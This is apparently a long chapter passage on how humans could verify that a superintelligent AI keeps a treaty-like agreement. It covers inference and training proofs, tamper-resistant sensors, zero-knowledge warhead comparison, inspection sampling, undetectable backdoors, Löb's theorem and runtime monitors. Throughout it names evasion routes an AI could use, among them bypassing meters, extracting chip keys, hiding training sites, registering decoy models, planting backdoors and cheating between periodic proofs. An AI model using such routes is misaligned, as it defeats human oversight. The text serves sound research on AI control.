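The AI doesn't have to prove every reply. The verifier can choose a random sample to check after the AI has sent its replies. If a proof takes 90 times the computation of the reply itself, proving one reply in a thousand adds only 9 percent to the total. Out of a million replies, the AI would have to prove 1,000. If an unregistered model had written 1 percent of the million, the chance that the sample included none of them would be less than one in 20,000. But sampling would almost certainly miss a single such reply, so replies to people with unusual power should always come with a proof.

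For the training clause, the parties need to check the starting point of the training as carefully as the steps. A certificate that begins with supposedly random initial weights is worthless if those weights belong to a finished model that took 10^26 operations to train. The parties can require the AI to calculate the initial weights from a random number that humans choose. They can check known public data by comparing its hash with that of a copy they already have.

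New data are harder to check. A commitment shows that an AI was trained on a certain file, but a much larger undeclared model could have written that file, and the AI would inherit some of that model's abilities. An auditor could search the file for banned material with ZKAudit, a 2024 system that uses proofs to answer questions about committed data, but the file doesn't show who wrote it.

The largest gap is that certificates cover only declared runs, so they can't rule out a larger run on hidden hardware. The parties can establish a narrower rule that every model in service must have certificates for its whole history, from the initial weights to the registered version, totaling at most 10^24 operations. Humans could then refuse to use any model without such a history. This would keep oversized models out of the services people rely on, but it wouldn't stop the AI from training one and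 using it in secret.

### Proving the answer instead of the model

A proof of inference shows where an answer came from, but not whether it is correct. For some tasks, the verifier can check the answer itself without knowing anything about the model. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum developed this idea in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024). They train a *self-proving model* to give an answer and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is correct.

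The main example is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198, the model answers 18 and also gives the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both numbers and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 must divide the left side of this equation, so it must divide 18 and can't be larger than 18. After training on worked examples, a small model gave a correct answer with a valid proof about 96 percent of the time.

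Chen and colleagues point out that soundness holds for every question, because it depends only on the verifier, while completeness holds only on average over the kinds of questions the model trained on. The model may therefore sometimes fail to prove a correct answer. This method suits the design clause well, because if the AI proves that its control software meets the specification, it doesn't matter which model wrote the software or how that model was trained. The method doesn't help with questions that have no proof system, which include most questions about the world.

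The parties may be able to ask only how accurate a predictive model is. With about 18,000 random labelled examples, a verifier can estimate a model's error rate to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence, no matter how large the model is. Determining whether a much better model was possible is harder. This matters if people ask an AI for a tool to diagnose a disease and suspect that it deliberately supplied a poor one.

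In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021), Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied how a verifier can check an untrusted prover's claim that the model it offers is nearly as accurate as the best one of a certain type. For some types of model, the verifier needs far fewer examples to check the claim than it would need to find a good model itself. For others, it needs almost as many. The results apply to fairly simple mathematical functions, not to large neural networks.

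Liang and colleagues show how to measure a language model's accuracy without revealing its weights. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the trainer can't prepare the model for them. The trainer then proves the model's score. Because the proof covers no training steps, the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training took. The proof would take an estimated 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, based on adding up separate measurements of the individual operations.

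These accuracy guarantees are averages over the questions the verifier asks, and the verifier has to draw those questions from the situations the model will face. An AI that behaved badly in one situation in a million would still get an almost perfect score and would pass a test of 18,000 random questions about 98 percent of the time.

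## Tying a proof to facts in the physical world

A proof about a training log or a list of servers shows what follows from those data, but not whether the data are true. Suppose the electricity meter at a data centre reads 1.4 megawatts, enough for about 1,000 AI chips with their cooling, while the site actually draws 14 megawatts. The AI can then give a valid proof, based on the meter reading, that the site ran no more than 1,000 chips. This is the *trusted-input problem*. A better proof system doesn't help, because the error is in the input and the reasoning is already correct. A sensor, like a human judge, is an oracle whose answers the proof cannot test.

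### From the cable to the proof

A meter reading goes through five steps before it supports a conclusion, and a capable AI could interfere with each of them.

| Step | What should happen | How the AI could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Event | All the site's electricity flows through the metered cable | Lay a second cable around the meter, or generate power on site |
| Sensor | The meter turns the current into a number | Change the calibration, or swap the meter |
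| Signing key | A chip in the meter signs the number, the time and a serial number | Copy the key and sign invented readings |
| Record | The signed readings go into a log, and the AI publishes its hash every hour | Leave readings out, or repeat old ones |
| Proof | The AI proves that the readings in the log stay under the limit | Exploit a flaw in the proof system |

Cryptography protects the last two steps fairly well. The AI can't alter a log after publishing its hash, and serial numbers reveal a missing or repeated reading. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check, ties each reading to the meter's key. An AI that broke the signature scheme mathematically could forge readings without tampering with the meter, so the parties should choose a scheme based on hashes.

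The second cable is harder to deal with because the meter works, its key stays secret, the log is complete and the proof is valid. Only someone who looks at the building, or measures something else about it, can discover the cheating.

### Seals and secure chips

The traditional way to protect an instrument is to seal it. A tamper-resistant case is hard to break into, and a tamper-evident case makes a break-in hard to hide. As an example of a simple seal, Harack and colleagues mention marking chips with glitter glue and photographing them, which works because the random pattern of glitter is hard to reproduce. But they consider both kinds of protection very difficult to achieve against a state willing to spend time and money on breaking them, and a superintelligence would presumably be no easier to keep out. Cameras and acoustic sensors can monitor the seals, but their readings need protection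 too.

A secret key inside a chip can serve as a more elaborate kind of seal. The manufacturer puts the key in a part of the chip that nobody is supposed to be able to read, and the chip uses it to sign a statement of which program it is running. This is called *remote attestation*, because the verifier can check the statement without knowing where the chip is. *Confidential computing* builds on it to run a program on data that even the machine's owner can't see. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support this, so an agreement could use it without waiting for new hardware.

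All of this depends on keeping the key secret, since anyone who extracts it can sign a statement about a program that never ran. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia didn't design the protection on its Hopper chips to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. In 2025 several research groups published physical attacks on the secure modes of widely used server processors. The attacks used inexpensive equipment to get around memory encryption, and some also obtained keys that sign attestations. Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against an attacker who can open the server. That may be acceptable for a bank that rents computers from a reputable company, but here the party under inspection controls the building where the servers are kept.

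The verifier can make such attacks riskier by sending each chip a random challenge every few seconds, because a chip that someone has taken apart will stop answering. This fails if the AI copied the key before the challenges began. An unanswered challenge is also weak evidence of tampering, since AI chips often break down.

Inspectors can't rule out hidden circuits by examining the chips, either. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody knows how to image every transistor without destroying the chip, or how to prove that two chips are identical. Inspectors could take apart a hundred chips and find nothing wrong, and the next chip could still contain a hidden circuit. The same problem applies to the computers that run the verifier's own program.

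Simpler chips are easier to trust, because inspectors can image a single-layer chip with larger components. Harack and colleagues therefore see more promise in separate devices, such as network equipment that records a hash of all the traffic passing through it, than in new security features inside AI chips. The parties could build the separate devices together using older technology, perhaps within several months, whereas the features inside AI chips would take years to design and install.

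### Instruments that the AI does not control

Inspectors who bring their own instruments don't have to trust the host's, but the host then worries that the instruments will collect more information than they should. Negotiators faced this problem with the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The two sides agreed on equipment that let American inspectors confirm that missiles leaving a particular Soviet factory were of a permitted type. The equipment had taken years to develop, starting long before the treaty was signed.

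One proposal for data centres keeps the inspectors' electronics entirely separate from the operator's. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, divides the light in the outgoing fibre-optic cable, sending one copy of the traffic to the inspectors' computer and the other to the operator's. The inspectors' computer may send out only hashes, and the operator can recompute every hash to check that it contains no stolen secrets. This covers only the traffic in that cable, so inspectors would also have to show that nothing else in the building can transmit. Harack and colleagues warn that this gets harder as transmitters, and the drones that might carry them in, become smaller.

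Measuring several different things gives more protection than measuring one thing carefully. Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat, so an AI that hides a second power cable must also hide the extra warmth in the cooling water and in infrared pictures of the roof. If three methods each have a 20 percent chance of missing a breach and they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8 percent. But if all three send their readings through one network that the AI has broken into, their agreement is no evidence that there was no breach. The instruments therefore need different makers, different communication lines and, ideally, different people to read them.

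In their 2025 report, Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules about data-centre computations today, but that about five years of serious effort would make it possible. They expect verification for AI-controlled weapons to remain limited even then. These estimates are for agreements between rival states, which have roughly equal abilities and can watch each other with spies and satellites. Humans inspecting a superintelligence might never be in that position.

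### Comparing warheads without looking inside

The most complete attempt to apply an interactive proof to a physical object comes from nuclear disarmament. When a country hands over a warhead for dismantling, inspectors must confirm that it is real without learning its design. Earlier systems measured the warhead and hid the data behind an *information barrier*, which shows only a green or red light. Both sides distrust such a device, because it could leak the host country's secrets or the host could have rigged the light.

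In 2012 Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret at all. They explain it with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two small bags contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number:

1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair, and uses a different number for each pair.
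2. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in these two buckets and accepts if the totals are equal.

The random number of marbles already in the buckets hides how many came from the bags. If the bags differ, Alice can pass the check only if one pair of buckets differs by exactly the opposite amount and Bob happens to leave that pair unopened. Her chance of passing is one in ten, and they can repeat the procedure until Bob is satisfied.

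*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which the same three scientists published in 2014, replaces the marbles with neutrons. A beam passes through the warhead and leaves an image on a set of detectors, much like an X-ray. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the detectors to the negative of the image it expects. The two exposures should add up to the same count at every point. If the agreed total is 1,200 and the host expects the warhead to produce a count of 700 at some point, it preloads 500 there.

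An inspector who tests a genuine warhead therefore sees the same flat image, with the same random variation around 1,200, that she would see if the beam had passed through empty air. She could have produced these numbers herself, as the definition of zero knowledge requires.

A dishonest host could preload the detectors with the negative of a fake warhead. To guard against this, the inspector waits until the host has prepared the detectors, then randomly assigns each set to an object. One of the objects is a reference warhead that she already trusts. If the other is a fake, its negative is paired with the reference warhead half the time. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. Cheating is also risky for the host, because a mismatch leaves a pattern on the detectors that may reveal part of the warhead's design.

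In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in a laboratory, using two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood in place of a warhead. Their detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics that could be hacked. When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the seven detectors showed a flat image with only the expected noise. The team then tried four fakes and easily detected three of them, which had cubes swapped from left to right, an added steel cube and a missing one. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one gave a weaker signal, which chance alone would produce about 1.3 percent of the time. The team recommends stricter criteria or repeated tests for such cases.

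Measurement noise also makes a cheating host more likely to succeed. Philippe and colleagues consider ten objects, of which only the reference is genuine. The host brings nine negatives of the fake and one of the real warhead. It escapes detection if the real negative is paired with the reference, which has a 10 percent chance, or if noise hides the mismatch. If noise hides a mismatch one time in ten, the host's chance of escaping is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 percent. Three rounds would bring this below 1 percent. The experiment used neither real warheads nor nuclear material, and the team says higher bubble counts and tests with nuclear material are still necessary.

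### The template that everyone has to trust

The protocol shows that the objects are the same, but not that any of them is a warhead. "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013), which calls this reference warhead the "golden warhead". In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) regard the lack of a confirmed reference as the main gap. Their panel of specialists from American weapons laboratories points out that all the objects the host has ever declared could match each other and still be identical to an empty container.

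The inspectors therefore need some other reason to trust the reference. The usual suggestion is to let them choose a warhead from a missile in active service, since a country that relies on its missiles is unlikely to arm them with fakes. Someone then has to guard that warhead continuously until the test, with the same seals and cameras as before. Later designs still need a trusted reference. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) describes an experiment that can distinguish between isotopes by using slower neutrons, but this method also compares each candidate with a genuine reference object.

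Marleau and colleagues mention other ways in which physical tests differ from mathematical ones. A genuine object can fail because of noise, so a single failure doesn't prove cheating. A host might also fail on purpose to keep others guessing about its weapons. And the results of a treaty test usually have to convince countries that weren't present, whereas the record of a zero-knowledge exchange is supposed to convince only the person who asked the questions.

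The identity clause of the specimen agreement has the same structure. The registered model serves as the golden warhead, and a matching hash shows only that the model in service is the registered one. If the AI registered a harmless model that it never meant to use for important work, every later comparison would be with the wrong model. As in the missile solution, an inspector could choose, without warning, a server that is doing valuable work and register the model running on it. To get a decoy registered, the AI would then have to use it for valuable work, but registration still wouldn't show that the model is safe.

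### How many sites to visit

Inspectors can't examine everything. Harack and colleagues expect tens of millions of AI chips around the world, and even one detailed inspection of a large data centre is a substantial job. Random visits are the obvious answer, and they work very well against widespread cheating. If a fraction f of a large number of sites break the rule, the chance that n random visits miss all of them is

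(1 − f)^n

If f is 1 percent, the chance that 300 visits all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The number of visits needed is almost the same for ten thousand sites as for a million. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes roughly 3/f visits, so if f is one in a thousand, a million sites would require about 3,000 visits.

As with sampled messages, random visits are much less useful against a single breach. If one of 1,000 declared sites breaks the rule, inspectors have to visit 950 to have a 95 percent chance of including it. An AI that needs only one secret site will use only one.

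These figures hold only if an inspector always recognises a breach. If she notices it half the time, the first example requires about 600 visits instead of 300. In the second, visiting each of the 1,000 sites once gives only a 50 percent chance of detecting the breach. The AI must also be unable to predict the visits or move its hardware to a site that inspectors have just left. To guard against such moves, inspectors can seal checked sites or keep every site eligible for another visit.

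This arithmetic doesn't apply to a site that the AI hasn't declared, because inspectors pick sites at random from the declared list. They wouldn't find the undeclared site even if they visited all 1,000 declared sites every day.

### What would show that there is nothing elsewhere

The inventory clause forbids computing hardware outside declared sites, so confirming compliance takes evidence about everywhere else such hardware could be. Scher and colleagues would use intelligence work, whistleblowers, inspectors, power monitoring, and records of chip sales. These methods can make hiding a site risky, but none gives a probability comparable to a soundness error, because nobody knows how likely a well-hidden site is to leave a trace.

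Counting a scarce ingredient is more systematic. Harack and colleagues point out that if inspectors know how many AI chips exist, every chip they account for leaves fewer for secret use. The supply chain makes chips easier to count, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. But the count must be very accurate. Suppose factories have made 10 million chips and inspectors find 99 percent of them. The missing 100,000 could complete a training run at the agreement's limit in seven hours, and about 80 chips could do it in a year. Chips made in a secret factory would also escape the count. Harack and colleagues reply that a state which spends heavily on declared production has less money and fewer engineers left for secret production, but a superintelligence may not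 need human engineers.

Power use and heat can sometimes replace a search of the whole world, because computation needs energy and can't avoid giving it off again. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second and 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the power needed depends heavily on the size and speed of the run:

| Secret training run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in 30 days | about 96,000 | 135 megawatts |
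| 10^24 operations in 30 days | about 960 | 1.35 megawatts |
| 10^24 operations in a year | about 80 | 0.11 megawatts |

A site that draws 135 megawatts needs large power lines and cooling equipment, and analysts can look for both in satellite images. The slow run at the bottom of the table uses less power than many supermarkets. If training across scattered sites loses little efficiency, as Harack and colleagues assume, the AI could also spread the run over dozens of buildings. National electricity statistics are far too coarse to reveal it. The United States uses roughly 500 gigawatts on average, so a 1 percent error could hide more than three million chips.

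A bound on power is therefore useful if the forbidden activity needs a lot of power, humans can measure that power without the AI's help, and the AI has not found a way to do the same work with much less. The last condition is an assumption about the prover's abilities, like the assumption that it cannot find hash collisions. Physics alone does little to justify it. The theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit at room temperature is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Even if every operation erased a thousand bits, 10^24 operations would need less than one kilowatt-hour. Today's chips use about a million times more, and nobody knows how much of that gap a superintelligence could close.

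The parties could rewrite the inventory clause to say that no undeclared site uses more than 10 megawatts. Satellites and grid operators could provide evidence for that. But a 10-megawatt site can perform about 9 × 10^25 operations a year, 90 times the limit in the training clause. The revised inventory clause would therefore rule out an industrial-scale hidden project, but not a smaller one that still broke the agreement.

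The territory clause, under which the AI builds nothing in areas reserved to humans, is easier to check because the parties can draw those areas on a map. Inspectors then know everywhere they need to search, and satellites can photograph all of it instead of a sample. A program can check the claim that no new structure more than ten metres across appears in these images, because the images are a finite set of data. Humans would have to operate the satellites, or compare images from several companies that the AI doesn't control, because a forged image is as harmful as a forged meter reading.

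Satellite images don't show what is underground or very small. Digging leaves piles of earth, and working machinery gives off heat, but a buried device that is switched off may produce no sign. The parties would have to decide how small an object could be and still do serious harm, and a superintelligence may be able to build a dangerous one much smaller than they expect. The images can therefore support a ban on factories in the reserved areas, but not a ban on putting anything there.

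## Why a proof about today does not bind future conduct

The specimen agreement's duration clause requires the AI and its successors to keep all the other terms for fifty years. Training logs and satellite images can show only what has already happened. For some programs, however, a proof can also cover all future behavior.

### A proof that covers every future run

Suppose a small program, the gate, controls an AI's access to a cluster of chips. The AI requests a number of operations, and the gate grants the request only if the running total would stay at or below the limit of 10^24. Two facts prove that the total never exceeds the limit. The total starts at 0, within the limit. If it is within the limit before a request, it is still within the limit afterwards, because the gate either refused the request or checked the new total before granting it. The total therefore stays within the limit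 for as long as the gate runs, whatever the AI requests. A statement that every step preserves in this way is an *invariant*.

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) shows how the kernel, the core of an operating system, can use proofs to safely run code from untrusted suppliers. The kernel publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may change. The supplier delivers the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel works backwards from the program's last instruction to compute the statement that must be true for the program to obey the policy, and checks that the proof establishes it. For programs that filter network traffic, this took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the programs then ran at full speed without further checks. Tampering can go undetected only if the altered program still obeys the policy. The check needs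 no randomness, and it works however intelligent the supplier is.

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) verified seL4, a complete kernel of 8,700 lines of code. They proved that it always follows its specification, so under their assumptions it never crashes or gets stuck in a loop, whatever other programs send it. The proof took about 20 person-years and relies on more than 150 invariants. They found 144 defects when they compared the code with the specification, even though several projects were already using the kernel.

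If the AI supplied a gate along with a proof like this, humans would know how the gate would behave in fifty years, as long as the program stays the same, the hardware works as the proof assumes, and nothing affects the program in a way the proof leaves out.

### When the conditions fail

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proof takes on trust. The list includes the processor, about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, the management of the cache (the processor's fast working memory), and the correct behaviour of any other device that can write to memory directly. In July 2026, 17 years after the original proof, a new release of seL4 (2026) fixed a possible crash in cache operations on an older type of processor.

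An AI could also deliberately break the conditions a proof relies on. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can change data it has no permission to access if it repeatedly reads nearby memory cells, an effect known as Rowhammer. A program can leak a secret through the time it takes to answer, and seL4's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover such leaks. Sison (2026) describes work on a proof that would cover them, but that proof depends on features the hardware has to provide.

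Learning breaks the first condition, because a neural network's program is mostly its weights, and training changes them. Even a small change can require a lot of new proof work. Klein and colleagues altered less than 5 percent of their code to add one feature, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17 percent of the original effort. AI can now do part of this work. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) reports that AI handled routine steps in proofs about cryptographic code, while engineers still had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants. AI will probably take over more of that too. But nobody knows an invariant that would guarantee that a large neural network keeps an agreement.

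The parties could instead treat the learning procedure as the fixed program. The proof would then have to show that the AI keeps to the terms whatever data it learns from, including data meant to corrupt it. Proving something about the gate is much easier, because the gate applies the same rule however much the AI changes.

Copying causes a different problem. If the AI runs 1,000 copies of the gate, each copy correctly stays within 10^24 operations, but together they can allow 10^27. The parties would need a proof about all the copies at once, and programs that run at the same time are much harder to reason about. The 2009 proof of seL4 covered only computers with a single processor.

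A successor to the AI is a different program, so the old proof doesn't apply to it. The agreement could forbid the AI from starting any program that hasn't passed a check, but that requires a check that works.

### Rice's theorem and its limits

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to rule out such a check. It concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have a property of this kind and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

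No algorithm can always tell whether a program will ever issue a forbidden order. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P with its output suppressed and issues the order as soon as P finishes. Q issues the order exactly when P eventually stops, so an algorithm that could always detect the order would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

A verifier can reject any program that arrives without a valid proof, so it doesn't have to decide correctly about every program. It will reject some harmless programs, but Rice's theorem doesn't forbid that. Necula and Lee concede that nobody can fully automate the search for proofs, but note that a supplier can make a program easier to prove safe by adding checks that slow it down a little. The comparison in the gate is such a check. If the AI can't prove that its control software is safe, it has to write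 different software.

Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prevent the parties from demanding programs built so that their behavior can be proved. But the AI's successor would probably be a neural network, and training doesn't produce a proof along with the weights. Without a proof, humans could only test the network and examine its weights.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Testing and examining a model can both fail to reveal a backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by slightly changing it, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount.

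One method works on any model. The company adds a component that checks whether certain digits of the application form a valid digital signature of the rest. If they do, the component gives whatever answer the company wants. Without the secret key, the bank has practically no chance of finding an application on which the altered model and the original disagree, however many it tries. Someone who examined the model's inner workings might still notice the component.

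Their other method resists detection even by someone who can examine all the weights. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. These numbers contain a hidden pattern that lets the company change the model's answers, but no efficient test can distinguish them from properly random ones. Distinguishing the resulting model from one trained without tampering would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard, such as certain lattice problems. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple types of network, not for large language models.

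These backdoors stay hidden only from inspectors with limited computing power, but human inspectors fit that description.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three defences:

- *A proof of training.* The company proves that it followed the prescribed procedure, with random numbers that it did not choose. This prevents the tampering, but only if the bank knows enough to prescribe the procedure. An AI that invents a new training method would be supplying the expertise as well as the computation.
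- *Further training.* The bank trains the model a little more, in the hope of destroying any backdoor. The signature method can be made to survive this.
- *Noise.* The bank adds random changes to each application before the model sees it, which can disrupt the company's small, precise change. The bank has to know roughly how large that change is, and too much noise makes the model useless.

In 2025 Goldwasser and three co-authors showed that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the right answers follow a linear function f, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. To find f(x) without asking the model about x itself, the user picks r at random, asks about x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each question on its own looks random, so it will almost never contain the trigger. This works only if the right answers follow a simple mathematical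 pattern, and judgements about whether an action keeps an agreement presumably don't.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that an attacker installs by mislabelling some of the training data. It proves that if training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those labels, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. This held in experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, where the attacker and defender both succeeded when the secret behind the trigger was simple and both failed when it was cryptographically hard. However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a careful attacker would not reveal any before using the backdoor. The theorem also doesn't cover backdoors planted through random numbers or written directly into the weights, and an AI that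 builds its own successor could use either method.

### Successors and Löb's theorem

Humans might instead rely on the AI to check its successor. Suppose the AI takes an action only if it can prove that the action keeps the agreement, and it wants to build a successor that works the same way. The AI can't examine every proof the successor will produce, so it has to accept in advance that whatever the successor proves is true.

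Martin Löb's 1955 theorem prevents this if the two systems are equally strong. Let T be a consistent proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. If T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T can already prove φ. In the words of *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

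The theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true".
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system can now prove that T does not prove φ.
3. Adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction only if T proves φ. The enlarged system has therefore proved its own consistency.
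4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. So T contradicts "φ is false", which means that T proves φ.

If the AI trusted everything that an equally strong successor could prove, including false statements such as that a forbidden action is allowed, then by Löb's theorem it could prove those statements itself, and its proofs would be worthless. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) summarises, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff concluded in 2013 that an agent can trust a successor's proofs in this way only if the successor uses a weaker logical theory, so each generation can prove less than the one before. They called this the *Löbian obstacle*.

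For an agreement of limited length, the loss could be very small. Let system 1 be ordinary mathematics, let system 2 add the axiom that whatever system 1 proves is true, let system 3 add the same axiom about system 2, and so on. If the AI builds one successor a month for fifty years, it can start with system 601 and move down one level each time. After 600 successors, the last one can still use all of ordinary mathematics. The plan fails if the AI builds more successors than expected. It also requires somebody to accept all the added axioms at the start.

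Researchers have suggested other ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act on them, or limiting which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's argument does not go through. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers systems that estimate how likely a statement is to be true instead of proving it. Such systems could plausibly trust themselves, according to the paper, but nobody has yet worked out how one would operate.

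*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also notes that successful AI systems now rely on statistical learning rather than logic. A neural network can build a successor without proving anything about it, so Löb's theorem won't slow the network down and limits only what it can guarantee.

For simple properties, humans can avoid the problem by keeping the checker outside the chain of successors. Each new version of the gate must come with a proof that it satisfies the original policy, and the same human-controlled program checks every proof, so no version has to rely on another's reasoning. This doesn't help with a successor's conduct in general, because nobody can write a policy that covers it.

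### What a monitor can enforce

Instead of predicting what a successor will do, humans could watch it and stop it just before it breaks a term. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce. The answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of promise:

- A *safety property* says that something bad never happens. If it does happen, the record up to that moment already proves the violation, and nothing that follows can undo it. "No training run exceeds 10^24 operations" is a safety property.
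- A *liveness property* says that something good eventually happens. No record of finite length can prove a violation, because the good thing might still come. "The AI will return control of the power grid" is a liveness property.

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. In his example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything else before serving the customer, but the seller can still do nothing.

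A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. If the AI has to return the grid by 1 January 2040, everybody will know on 2 January whether it has. But the monitor still can't enforce the promise, because stopping the AI doesn't keep the deadline from passing, so it can only report the violation.

Some terms are neither type of property. Whether a secret has influenced an AI's messages depends on what the AI would have written if the secret had been different, but a monitor sees only what the AI did write. The monitor could enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the AI to send anything after it reads a secret file, but this would also block harmless messages.

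Schneider also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant action, that it can stop the program, and that the program can't interfere with the monitor. All three assumptions are doubtful for a superintelligence with copies on many computers. Stopping the superintelligence could also be dangerous if hospitals and power stations depended on it.

### Turning promises into present facts

A monitor that can take actions itself can do more than one that can only stop a program. If the customer's money and the seller's goods are both in a locked warehouse, the warehouse owner can complete the exchange even if the seller does nothing. Similarly, the AI could carry out part of its promise when the agreement is signed, while humans can still check it and respond.

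The AI can hand over a deposit, something it values and will lose if it breaks a term. The transfer is on record, so it is easy to prove. The deposit has to be large if inspectors are likely to miss a breach. Suppose a breach is worth $1 billion to the AI and inspectors have a 5 percent chance of detecting it. The AI then gains on average by cheating unless the deposit is worth more than $20 billion to it. No deposit is large enough if a successful breach would give the AI control of everything, including the deposit.

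An AI that gives up the digital keys controlling a power station or a weapon can prove that it has handed them over, but not that it has kept no copies. Humans should therefore change the locks and generate new keys on a computer the AI has never had access to. They can split each new key among five people so that any three can use it together. The AI would then have to deceive or rob three of them, unless it could get control without the key.

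Inspectors can watch the destruction of chips or factories, but this only delays a violation for as long as the other side needs to rebuild. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019 and tested a missile of a banned type 16 days later. If rebuilding takes 18 months and inspectors would notice it within a month, humans have at least 17 months to respond. They would probably overestimate how long a superintelligence needs to rebuild, and any equipment it never declared would still exist.

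### Proofs renewed at intervals

If the AI has nothing to hand over, it can prove its compliance again at regular intervals. The parties can give each proof an expiry date, so that a data centre supplies power only to servers with a proof less than a day old. This rule is a safety property, and a simple monitor at the data centre can enforce it. If the AI stops sending proofs, its servers lose power, and nobody has to prove a breach. This method works only for resources that humans control.

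The main weakness is the time between proofs. With monthly proofs, about 960 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 operations and delete the evidence before the next proof. With daily proofs, the same run would have to finish within a day, which would take about 29,000 chips, and that many are much harder to hide. But no interval is short enough for an action that takes seconds and can't be undone, such as releasing a pathogen or copying the model to a hidden server. Each proof should also cover the whole period since the last one, so that the AI can't change something and restore it before the next check.

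### One certificate for the whole log

One proof an hour for fifty years would add up to about 438,000 proofs. Valiant (2008), in *Incrementally Verifiable Computation*, found a way to replace such a series with a single short proof. He imagines a computation that takes many human generations. Each generation passes on the current state and must also convince the next that nobody has made a mistake so far.

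In Valiant's method, the prover certifies each step and then merges the certificates in pairs. Each merged certificate shows, in effect, that the prover had valid certificates for both steps, and it is no longer than either of them. The prover keeps merging the results in pairs, and about 19 rounds are enough to cover 438,000 hours. For the training clause, the state could be the total number of operations for each model and a hash of the log so far. Someone born after the signing could verify the entire history with a single check.

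The phrase "I have seen" is essential because valid-looking certificates for false claims exist, even though they are hard to find. A proof that a certificate merely *exists* would therefore not show that the claim is true. Valiant has to assume that anyone who can produce a merged certificate has the evidence behind it, which he calls an "unusual and very strong assumption". *Verifiable Streaming Computation and Step-by-Step Zero-Knowledge* (Afshar and Goyal, 2025) uses more standard assumptions for data that arrive continuously, as log entries do. Its method can also hide the data from the verifier.

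An AI with enough computing power could still forge the certificate, and a forgery would affect more than one report. If the AI learns in 2060 how to break the cryptography, any later certificate for the whole log will prove nothing, even about entries from 2030. Humans should therefore archive a certificate and the hash of the log every month.

A running certificate doesn't solve the trusted-input problem either, because it covers only what is in the log. It also covers nothing after the latest entry, so the AI could break the agreement an hour later, however long the certified history is.

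## Trusting the program that does the checking

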